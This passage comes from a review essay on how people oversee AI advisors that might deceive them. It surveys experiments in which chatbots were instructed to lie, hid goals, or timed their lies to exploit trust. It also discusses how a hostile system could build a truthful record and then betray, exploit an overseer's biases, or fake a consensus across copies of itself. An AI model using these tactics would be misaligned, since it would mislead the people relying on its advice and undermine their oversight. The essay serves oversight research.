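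Disclosure nearly doubled the share of these choosers who made the worse choice, but a researcher who had measured only trust would have concluded that it protected them. Reducing the social pressure lowered compliance. Choosers complied less when the disclosure came from the experimenters in a private note, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

An engineer who rejects an AI system's advice may feel little pressure of this kind, because nobody is watching and the system loses no prize. She might feel more if a colleague had built the system or her company had staked its reputation on it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that people also worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation of bias. This worry was just as much a problem when the law required the disclosure, but weaker when the disclosure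 came from an outside source.

Disclosure can increase trust instead. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and be more persuaded. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about what the disclosure meant.

### How far the disclosure findings go

The stakes in the dice experiments were small. It may be reasonable to give up a chance at a voucher to avoid an awkward moment, and people might choose differently if their savings were at risk. Sah and colleagues more than doubled the value of the better die in their second experiment and found that the effect did not weaken, but the top prize was still only a $50 voucher.

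Laboratory results are also mixed on whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments suggesting that feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce the harm. They counter that disclosure works best in experiments that make the advisor's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious, and that disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in fields such as medicine. Cain's dissertation argues that biased professionals often don't realise they are biased, so their clients have no obvious lie to look for.

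That is a good objection to relying on disclosure in medicine, but it applies less to an adversarial AI system. An overseer who has good reason to think a system lies deliberately is in a position closer to that of the participants in the experiments where disclosure worked. She would still need to know the system's goal, because she can't tell from a warning that it may be misaligned whether its estimates are too high or too low.

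In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy again used coin jars but added competition and reputation. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make biased advice worse and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. In a later review, *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues for policies that resolve conflicts of interest instead of merely revealing them.

### Distrust of both steady and changing advice

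In the disclosure experiments, judges either knew exactly what the advisor wanted or had no particular reason to ask. An overseer is more likely to know only that the advisor might be biased, and to look for clues in its advice. The model by Kamijo and colleagues, discussed earlier, describes advisors who lose trust by either changing or repeating their advice. They tested it on 262 people at a Japanese university.

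A computer chose a blue or red pot, in which three of the five balls matched the pot's colour. The pot stayed the same for the whole game. In each round, the advisor drew three balls, putting each one back, and told the guesser "blue" or "red". The guesser then guessed the pot's colour. An unbiased advisor earned money when the guess was right. A biased one earned money when the guesser chose a particular colour, which was equally likely to be blue or red. Guessers knew the chance that their advisor was unbiased, which was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. Nobody learned the right answer until the end.

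In most groups, guessers had no information besides the advice, so according to the theory they should always follow it, even if there is a 50% chance that the advisor is biased. An unbiased advisor who goes by the majority of three balls is right 65% of the time in the first round, and a biased one is right half the time, so the first hint is right 57% of the time, which is better than guessing.

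When a human advisor might be biased, guessers followed the advice only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow it just after it changed, and also less likely the longer it had stayed the same. When they knew that the advisor was unbiased, changes still made them less likely to follow the advice, but repetition did not. This suggests that they took repetition as a sign of bias and changes as a sign of ignorance.

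Some of the distrust of changes was probably justified. An advisor should base each hint on all the balls drawn so far, but 90% of the unbiased advisors' hints matched the majority in the current round. Suppose such an advisor says "red" three times and then "blue". Each hint is equally good evidence, so there is about a 77% chance that the pot is red, and the guesser should reject the latest hint. She couldn't know that advisors behaved this way, but she might reasonably have suspected it.

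Distrusting an advisor for repeating the same hint is harder to defend. If an unbiased advisor keeps saying "red", the pot probably is red, and if a biased one does, the hint is no worse than a guess. Repetition was also a poor sign of bias. In the first ten rounds, biased human advisors changed their hints 2.9 times on average and unbiased ones 3.7 times, a difference that could be due to chance. An overseer who treats a system's consistency as suspicious may therefore reject good advice and learn little about whether the system is trying to mislead.

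Some guessers also drew one ball of their own each round. This didn't lead them to reject more good advice and score worse, as it could have in theory. They mainly followed hints that agreed with the balls they had seen so far, and they followed fewer wrong hints than guessers who had only the advisor's hints. Even weak evidence of their own seems to have helped them catch some bad advice.

In other groups, the advisor was a simple computer program. Guessers followed its hints about 6 percentage points more often overall than those of human advisors, though that estimate is uncertain, and repetition discouraged them less. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that expert committees could regain public trust by using formal procedures of this kind and publishing how they work.

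The same result is less encouraging for someone overseeing an AI system that might be hostile. The programs could also be biased, and guessers knew how likely that was. Compliance increased most clearly for hints from biased advisors, which guessers followed about 15 percentage points more often when the advisor was a program. This did little harm in a game where biases towards red and blue were equally common and the guesser had no better information, but it could do a lot of harm if the biases were in one direction.

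The comparison between humans and programs has other weaknesses. Each group had only about 20 guessers, and Kamijo and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance. Games with programs lasted 20 rounds, while those with possibly biased humans lasted 10. The guessers had also read exactly how the programs chose their hints, including their 10% error rate, whereas people who oversee AI systems seldom know the rule behind the advice.

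## Experiments with AI advisors set to mislead

The biased programs in Kamijo and colleagues' game could only output "blue" or "red". A chatbot can also argue for its answer and reply to objections, which might make its misleading advice more persuasive or easier to catch. Several research groups have tested this by instructing chatbots to mislead people. Jones and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies, which consisted of four experiments with hypotheses registered in advance.

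### Five conversations with an advisor

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and many had surprising answers. For example, students had to say which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that is accelerating forwards, and the correct answer is forwards. Students got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

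Each student then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor" and answered each one again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model. The researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for four right answers (a helpful record), two right and two wrong (mixed), or four wrong (unhelpful), depending on the group. Students learned the right answer after each conversation.

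The fifth conversation tested the effect of this record, using a question the student had been unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. The advisor always argued against the student's first answer, so it was right about half the time regardless of its record.

Someone that unsure might have changed her answer without any advice. Jones and colleagues estimated how often this would happen as

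(1 − c) / 2

where c is her confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who is certain never switches by chance, and one who has no idea switches half the time. The average here was 40%.

The advisor persuaded 95% of students when its record was helpful, 80% when it was mixed and 61% when it was unhelpful. Students therefore adjusted to the record, but not by enough. Most still adopted the advice of an advisor that had been wrong all four times. The engineer's formula gives such an advisor a one in six chance of being right next time, so its advice is a reason to choose the opposite answer.

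A good record also made lies more effective. When an advisor that had previously been helpful argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, it persuaded 96% of the 24 students.

### The same record without feedback

The second experiment was the same, except that its 128 students never learned the right answers. The advisor persuaded 90% of them when its record was helpful, 88% when it was mixed and 89% when it was unhelpful, even though the unhelpful record was four wrong answers in a row.

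The design made this result more likely. In every group, the advisor agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, and the student had been very confident about all four. People without feedback tend to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, but here a perfect advisor and one that was always wrong agreed with students equally often. The engineer would learn more from agreement, because a more accurate system would agree with her more often.

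The students still judged the arguments to some extent. In the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with students who had no feedback, it persuaded them in 81% of the early conversations where it was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. But students who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

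### Lies about something the judge is sure of

The third experiment, with 420 students, tested whether people also give up answers they are confident in. The fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had conversations as before, while others saw only a hint, a single message naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many adopted the wrong answer. About 3% would have done so by chance.

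| Advisor's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four right answers | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Four wrong answers | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

After telling the truth four times, the advisor talked 67% of students out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of, which shows how well the strategy of Sobel's enemy can work.

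Feedback protected students from the advisor that was always wrong, cutting its success rate at misleading them from 48% to 21%. But it seems to have made them more vulnerable to the advisor that had been right until then, whose success rate rose from 38% to 67%. A gap that large would be unusual by chance in groups of about 50. Checking an advisor's past answers can therefore increase the harm if the advisor later misleads.

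Feedback also showed students that they had been confidently wrong about two of the first four questions, so they may have lost faith in their own answers as well as gained faith in the advisor. Doubting their own answers would have been reasonable, because 45% of the answers that people in these experiments gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. By the engineer's formula, an advisor that has been right four times out of four has an 83% chance of being right next time. Someone who is right only 55% of the time should follow it unless she thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that it has started to lie.

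Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, but a good record increased the influence of both. Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence that a good record increased the advisor's influence more in conversations than in hints. Students may simply have learned how often its answers were right.

### Human persuaders

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human persuaders. The researchers recruited 386 adults online and had some of them play the advisor and argue for assigned answers. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and the advisor's record was either helpful or mixed.

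In the last conversation, where the advisor always disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the human advisors often couldn't explain why an answer was right. When arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. The human advisors had no special knowledge of the questions, so an expert might have done much better.

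GPT-5 needed little track record to persuade people. In the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, while human advisors persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and falls when people see mistakes. In the reputation models described earlier, by contrast, a hostile advisor has to tell the truth for a while before its lies have much effect. A good record may still help somewhat. In an unplanned comparison, GPT-5's success rate was 74% in the first conversation of the mixed group and 90% in the last conversation of the helpful group.

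### A limited advantage for the truth

If right answers are easier to defend than wrong ones, people have some protection from bad advice even without feedback. Human advisors in the fourth experiment persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. GPT-5 persuaded 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues then combined all four experiments, using only conversations in which the advisor's record gave no clue whether its current answer was right. The language models succeeded 81% of the time with right answers and 71% with wrong ones. The advantage for right answers was about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50% confident and 17 points among those who had been 90% confident, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to mislead. Right answers therefore had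 the smallest advantage when people were unsure, which is usually when they ask a chatbot.

Correct answers also had an advantage because models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong one. They conceded in 8% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a correct answer. Without the concessions, the overall advantage of correct answers was slightly smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so this protection may already be disappearing.

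People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers but didn't seem any harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

### How far these results apply

All the evidence about advice without feedback comes from students at one American university. They earned nothing for being accurate. They had five short conversations in a single session, whereas an overseer may use the same system for years. They were warned that the advisor "may not always be correct", but not that it might be lying. People with a specific reason to suspect the advisor might have been more careful.

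The difficulty of the questions also makes the students look more gullible than they were. Someone who would do no better than a coin flip on a question does well to follow any advisor that is more likely to be right than wrong. So a student who assumed the advisor was honest and reasonably well informed was right to follow it, at least until feedback showed otherwise. Engineers and doctors usually know more about their own decisions than these students knew about balloons in cars, though this advantage may be small when an AI system is much more capable than they are.

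### A hostile member of a team

Jones and colleagues fixed in advance which answers the advisor would defend. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant chose when to lie as it played 25 rounds of trivia with each of 25 teams of three university students.

In each round, the students answered a question separately, saw the assistant's answer, and discussed it in a chat. Each student then divided a fixed number of points among the team's members, including the assistant. The team scored the points given to members who had answered correctly, and then learned the correct answer. A team therefore did well if its members knew whom to trust on each question.

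For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. For the other 15, it tried to lower the team's score. If it had lied every time, the team would soon have stopped trusting it, so it used predictions of how the team would react to decide whether to lie. With 12 teams, the predictions came from a psychological model of trust similar to the engineer's formula, and with the other 13 they came from data on how people had played the game.

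On average, teams scored less in the hostile rounds than in the first ten. The drop was clear for teams facing the assistant that relied on data, but could have been due to chance for the others. The data-based assistant also did significantly more harm than the other one. As the hostile rounds went on, students learned to distrust it and put fewer points on its answers, but Musaffar and colleagues say this came only after significant harm. Students learned much less about each other, and hardly changed how many points they put on their best and worst teammates' answers.

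The study had no group with an honest assistant throughout, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the timing of the lies. If a team always puts a quarter of its points on an assistant whose accuracy falls from 75% to 40%, the team's score falls by about 9 percentage points, even if the assistant's mistakes are random. A better comparison would be an assistant that made the same number of mistakes at random. Teams chose a similar mix of easy and hard questions in both parts of the game, which makes it less likely that the questions became harder.

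Musaffar and colleagues then replayed the games for four language models. In each round, a model saw everyone's answers, the students' chat, and who had been right before, but not the question. It then divided the points. Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the students, while GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse.

All four models scored significantly lower in the hostile rounds, even though the researchers had warned them that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose and told them to look for such teammates. The students got no such warning. The general warning didn't prevent the harm, although nobody tested the models without it. Scores fell the most for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason step by step before answering, mainly because they had scored highest in the honest rounds. All four models date from early 2025 or before, so newer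 ones may do better.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested single written explanations instead of conversations. The 205 participants each saw 40 questions, each with an AI system's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong but had explanations designed to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

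Participants based their trust on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who relied on what they already knew were much better at telling the two apart, rating their trust at 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, wrong answers got about 0.4 points less trust than right ones, so participants had some ability to distinguish them.

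The subject and difficulty of the question made a large difference.

| Type of question | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Easy questions on any subject | 3.69 | 4.98 |

In medicine and business, people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in these fields can look factual and authoritative even when the answer is wrong, whereas people can check a mathematical argument for themselves.

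People tended to trust explanations more when they resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics, and less when they were flattering. Jones and colleagues, however, found that models succeeded more often when they flattered people at the start of a conversation. Only Fan and colleagues varied flattery deliberately, so their evidence about its effect is stronger. The findings may also differ because flattery works better in a conversation than in a single paragraph.

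Every wrong answer came with a misleading explanation and every right answer with a valid one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a persuasive explanation from the effect of the answer being wrong. Fan and colleagues measured only trust, so their results also don't show how many people would have acted on the wrong answers.

In an earlier experiment with GPT-3, a much weaker model, explanations had already made deceptive systems more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated how much they believed news headlines before and after the model called true headlines false and false ones true.

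### Assistants with a hidden goal

An assistant can mislead by steering someone towards a bad choice as well as by defending a wrong answer to a factual question. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. The chatbot was either neutral or had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option.

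With the manipulative chatbot, people moved to a harmful option in about 61% of financial decisions and 42% of personal ones. With the neutral chatbot, they did so in 28% or 36% of financial decisions (the article gives both figures) and 13% of personal ones. In financial decisions, people switched to the best option 32% of the time with the neutral chatbot, compared with 5% with the manipulative one.

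A third version of the chatbot also had a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, but it was no more successful at changing people's choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health without revealing its goal. It could change both what people believed and what they did, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict its success. An overseer who searches transcripts for such tactics may therefore miss a system that strongly influences people without them.

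The smallest of these studies looked at what people did on a real computer. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to secure a work laptop with help from a new security chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice on three tasks and then, without warning, harmful advice on two more. For example, it might recommend a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the harmful advice, four followed some of it and three followed none.

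People were most suspicious of harmful advice about encryption and screen locks, which conflicted with what they already knew. The chatbot also advised running several antivirus programs at once, because one might catch what another missed. People generally accepted this advice because the reasoning matched their own beliefs. But they had no internet access to check the chatbot's advice, and the written instructions told them to base some of their decisions on it, so some may have been obeying the experimenters more than trusting the chatbot.

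Jones and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Benton and colleagues, *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models*, as evidence that language models can sabotage people's business decisions.

### Telling error from intent

An overseer who notices wrong advice needs to know why it was wrong, because giving all the system's advice less weight is a reasonable response to incompetence but not to selective lies.

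Jones and colleagues asked students how likely it was that the advisor had made errors or had incorrect information, and that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. After four wrong answers with feedback, students rated these explanations 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. After a mixed record, they rated both 4.9. The students knew that the advisor was often wrong but seemed unable to tell whether it was wrong on purpose. Jones and colleagues warn that people may therefore mistake signs of misalignment for innocent errors and respond with too little caution.

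The wording of the questions makes this finding less certain. A student who was sure the advisor was lying could still have agreed that it had made errors. Asking students to choose between the two explanations would have been a better test.

The record itself contained some evidence of intent. An advisor guessing between two possible answers gets four in a row wrong only once in 16 attempts. A student who at first saw a 5% chance that the advisor was trying to be wrong and a 95% chance that it was guessing should have raised the 5% to 46% after four wrong answers. Trick questions weaken this evidence, though, because they can make an honest advisor wrong more than half the time.

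Some evidence suggests that people can sometimes sense an advisor's motive. In the third experiment, students without feedback rated the advisor that was always wrong as more deceptive than the one that had been right, even though they didn't think it had made more errors. The second experiment found no such difference. In the financial tasks in Sabour and colleagues' study, 13% of people with the basic manipulative chatbot, 29% of those with the version that used psychological tactics, and none of those with the neutral chatbot mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. The extra tactics may have made the chatbot's motive easier to notice without making the chatbot more effective.

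### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

Students in the first experiment followed the always-wrong advisor 61% of the time. When asked afterward how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave it 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, students in the second experiment correctly thought that the advisor with the helpful record had made fewer mistakes than the other two, but all three persuaded them equally often.

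In the dice experiments, people also chose the worse die on the advice of someone they distrusted, but social pressure is a less likely explanation when the advisor is a chatbot. The students may have felt they had little to lose, since they were almost guessing on the last question and earned nothing for getting it right. They also rated the advisor only after the last conversation and its feedback, so some may have become more critical of the advisor after following its advice.

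User ratings can also fail to reveal harm. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment on financial decisions, 87% of people who used the basic manipulative chatbot called it helpful, not far below the 98% for the neutral one. In a company survey about an AI system, staff could therefore report distrusting advice they still follow, or being pleased with a system that is misleading them.

### How the studies differ

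| Study | What researchers told the judge | Feedback | How the advisor misled | Honest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The advisor might be wrong | Some groups | Argued for assigned answers | Advisor with a helpful record |
| Musaffar and colleagues | To form their own opinion of the AI | Every round | Chose when to lie | The same teams' first ten rounds |
| Fan and colleagues | No warning described | None | Explanations written in advance | Right answers with valid explanations |
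| Sabour and colleagues | Nothing about the hidden goal | Only after the study | Argued for a harmful option | Neutral chatbot |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Nothing about the hidden goal | Only after the study | Argued for one side | None; one-sided information cards |
| Lit and colleagues | They were testing a new chatbot | Only after the study | Bad advice on the last two tasks | The first three tasks |

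The human judges in these studies had little reason to suspect a hostile advisor. The researchers didn't tell them how likely one was, so there is no exact standard for how much weight they should have given the advice. An overseer who has read about misaligned AI may be more careful, but experiments in which people suspected their human advisors suggest that she would also lose some of the benefit of honest advice.

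In the studies that gave judges feedback during the task, the feedback was immediate and always correct. These are the easiest conditions for learning whom to trust, yet an advisor could still do well by telling the truth first or by choosing when to lie. Only Musaffar and colleagues' assistant planned its lies around how the judges were likely to react. The other studies may therefore underestimate what a capable hostile system could achieve. However, their advisors also had an advantage that such a system might lack, because the researchers had chosen questions or decisions on which people were easy to mislead.

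Comparison with an honest chatbot matters most for estimating how much harm deception adds. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people made harmful financial choices about half as often with a neutral chatbot that was trying to help as with a manipulative one. Without the neutral chatbot, the researchers might have attributed all the harmful choices to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues' information cards are a weaker comparison, because even an honest chatbot may persuade people more than cards do.

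## Experiments with several advisors, some of them dishonest

Most judges in the experiments so far had one advisor at a time. An overseer can often put the same question to several AI systems, hoping that the honest ones will outvote or expose the others. The weighting methods described earlier limit her regret over many decisions with feedback, but on a single decision she has to combine the answers without knowing which advisors are honest.

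### The median and the mean

Suppose the engineer asks five systems about a line whose true capacity is 100 megawatts. Three honest systems estimate 94, 101 and 104, and two hostile systems trying to get the line overloaded both report 160. The mean is about 124, but the median, or middle value when the five are sorted, is 104. If the hostile systems reported 1,000 instead, the mean would rise to about 460 and the median would stay at 104. The median stays within the range of the honest estimates as long as dishonest systems are a minority, but a dishonest majority can move it to any value.

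The median is slightly less accurate than the mean when all the systems are honest. If their errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, the standard deviation of the error is about 4.5 megawatts for the mean of five estimates and 5.4 for their median.

Yes-or-no questions offer less protection, because a lie can't stand out by being extreme. If five honest systems are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 99% of the time. If one of them is replaced by a dishonest system that has the right answer and always votes against it, the majority is right 95% of the time. With two dishonest systems, all three honest ones have to be right, which happens 73% of the time, barely better than the 70% the engineer manages alone.

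This assumes that the honest advisors don't share a fault. Yaniv (2006), in *The Benefit of Additional Opinions*, notes that even a few extra opinions help, but that the gains shrink as the advisors become more biased or their opinions more correlated. If all five systems learned from the same faulty data and overstate capacity by 20 megawatts, the mean and the median will both be about 20 megawatts too high. Even without a common bias, if the correlation between any two systems' errors is 0.5, averaging any number of them is no better than averaging two with independent errors. Five copies of one hostile model are worse still, since they can all give the same false answer.

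### Two games of chess

Miller and colleagues suggested a version of their chess experiment with several advisors. Before each move, the player would hear from both friendly and hostile advisors, with most of the advice coming from the hostile ones, and the advisors might debate in front of her. In 2023 a few chess amateurs tried something similar with human advisors. The organiser, Zane, described the first game in *Deception Chess* (2023).

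Alex played against a chess program while three stronger players advised him. Zane was honest, but Adam and Aphyer wanted Alex to lose. All four discussed the moves in an online chat for about two and a half hours. Alex won, but when he had to say who was honest, he gave a 70% probability that it was Aphyer.

Alex concentrated more on judging the moves than on judging the advisors. He took it as a strong sign when all three agreed, and he avoided positions that looked risky, even when the advisors strongly recommended them. He found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one.

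The dishonest advisors did Alex little harm. Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex late in the game, but the program played so badly that the game ended before that could happen. Miller and colleagues had foreseen that a hostile oracle could have this problem, because its good advice might leave the player in such a strong position that he no longer needs help. Aphyer once invented a danger to Alex's queen to talk him out of a move that Zane favoured, but a computer analysis later showed that the danger was real. Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach an endgame that Zane thought was winning, which everyone found suspicious.

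Max lost the second game. He was new to chess and had one honest advisor, Conor, and two dishonest ones, Blake and Henri, all far better than he was. Running short of time, he followed Blake's advice to capture a rook, though Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, and the game ended soon afterwards. Max later said he was sure Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but once he knew, he correctly picked Henri as the second with 90% confidence.

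The player who misjudged his advisors won, while the one who judged them correctly lost. Max may have made up his mind about Blake only after the blunder. Still, an overseer who can judge the advice itself can do well without working out who is lying, and she may find out who is lying too late for it to help.

Zane was worried that the liars seemed to have a much greater advantage when the skill gap was wider. Max couldn't follow a discussion that went more than a move or two ahead, so the advisors had to argue from general principles, and Conor found it harder to show why his suggestions were better. If this is right, arguments between advisors help least when the advisors are much more skilled than the overseer, which is when the overseer most needs them.

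Zane also cautioned that Max had misunderstood some of the chess notation, had played at least one move that nobody intended, and had been rushed by the three-hour limit. One reader objected that these problems belong in the test, because people who rely on AI advice will also be confused and short of time. Another replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if all his advisors were honest. The first reader answered that an honest advisor should prevent such mistakes, and that it is also worth knowing if distrust stops the player from pausing for a lesson in notation. That seems a fair point about what the experiment should include, but it doesn't show how much the lies contributed to Max's defeat. Measuring that would require giving similar beginners three honest advisors, or none.

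The first game has the same gap, since Alex might have won without the advisors. Zane couldn't find an opponent who would reliably beat Alex and reliably lose to the advisors. Zane organised only two games, so they are useful mainly as a trial of the method.

### Ignoring the odd one out

The honest advisor was outnumbered in both games, and people tend to ignore whoever disagrees with the rest. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey (2004) found in *Combining advice* that people discount an extreme opinion when they see it once in a small set. In their main study, where the outlying opinion could be accurate or inaccurate, feedback easily strengthened the habit of discounting outliers but was less effective at undoing that habit.

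The habit of discounting outlying advice protects a judge from a dishonest minority, much as taking the median would. It does harm when the outlier is the only honest advisor, whom the judge might continue to discount even after that advisor is proved right.

A judge's own opinion also affects whom she treats as an outlier. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (2007), asked 170 students for the dates of 24 historical events. The students then saw two, four or eight estimates drawn at random from other students' answers, and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The advice improved their answers substantially, but they tended to ignore the opinions furthest from their own, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call egocentric trimming. They would have gained more by ignoring the opinions furthest from the group's consensus.

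A liar who knows what the judge thinks can exploit this. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that the 100-megawatt line can carry 125. The honest systems again estimate 94, 101 and 104, but the two liars now give 130. If she drops the two estimates furthest from her own, she discards two honest ones, 94 and 101. The average of the other three and her own figure is 122, whereas the median of the five systems' estimates is still 104.

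A judge who stays too close to her own opinion also loses more accuracy as the number of good advisors grows. Suppose all the advisors are honest, independent and as accurate as the judge, and she moves 39% of the way to their average, the typical weight for a single advisor. With one advisor, she does almost as well as she would with the best possible weight. With eight, she keeps 39% of her original error variance, while the best possible weight would leave 11%.

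People can also be too impressed by agreement. In a 2011 comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, Yaniv summarised experiments in which people overvalued "spurious consensus", his term for agreement between sources that aren't independent, and undervalued independent opinions that conflicted. An overseer with the same bias would put too much trust in agreement between three copies of one model, and too little in the opinions of three different models that disagreed.

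### Second opinions on AI advice

The simplest panel has two advisors. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that judged 15 out of 20 reviews correctly. In an experiment with 428 people, some also saw another person's judgement of each review. Those who did followed the model less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy didn't clearly change. An experiment with 516 people gave similar results whether the second opinion was said to come from a person or from another AI model.

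None of these second opinions was a deliberate lie, but some were nearly worthless. In one group they agreed with the model on only 30% of reviews, or about six out of 20. Because the model made only five mistakes, a second opinion that disagreed with it 14 times was wrong in at least nine of those cases, and so was right on at most 55% of all reviews. People in this group changed their reliance the most. A bad second advisor can therefore make people less willing to follow good advice just by contradicting it.

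In a third experiment with 336 people, some could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed less of the model's wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the model. Asking selectively makes sense if people have some idea of when the model is wrong, but a hostile model would try to look most convincing when it is wrong.

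### Panels of AI advisors

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested larger panels. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered, saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AI models, and answered again. Each model was right 70% of the time, and participants were right about 64% of the time before seeing advice.

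In two of the tasks, three models helped people more than one model did. Accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating, with no clear difference for reoffending. Five models were no better than three. When the panel of five split three to two, people's answers didn't improve.

The panels also show how people react to a dissenter. The table covers only panels of three and questions where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

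| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Two to one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Two to one | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Two to one | 37% | 65% |

People followed split panels less than unanimous ones, whether the majority was right or wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenter eases the pressure to conform, and they recommend showing minority views to users. But the two percentages in each row add up to between 91 and 111, not far from the 100 that random switching would give. Dissent seems to have made people more reluctant to follow the majority without making them much better at telling when it was wrong.

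A hostile advisor could use either reaction. If it controls the whole panel, it can make its lies very persuasive by having every member agree. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone can copy AI systems to create an "artificial majority". An advisor with only one seat can dissent whenever the others are right, and people may then reject good advice. This second effect is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the models were honest and tended to disagree on harder questions, where people had more reason to keep their own answers. A test with planted dissent would show how much the dissent itself matters.

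In a further experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the models faces, names and a conversational style, but this made no clear difference to how much people relied on them.

### Arguments for both answers

An overseer can ask one system to argue both sides instead of consulting several advisors. Researchers study this as a form of scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment on it led by the company Modulo Research. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, an older language model that had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

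People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's 75%. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that the arguments did raise accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. But people who read them moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the researchers found no clear sign that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their final probabilities were also slightly less accurate, perhaps because the arguments made them doubt some of the model's right answers.

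Questioning the model sometimes worked. The longer version describes 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. A lying model would presumably be more consistent.

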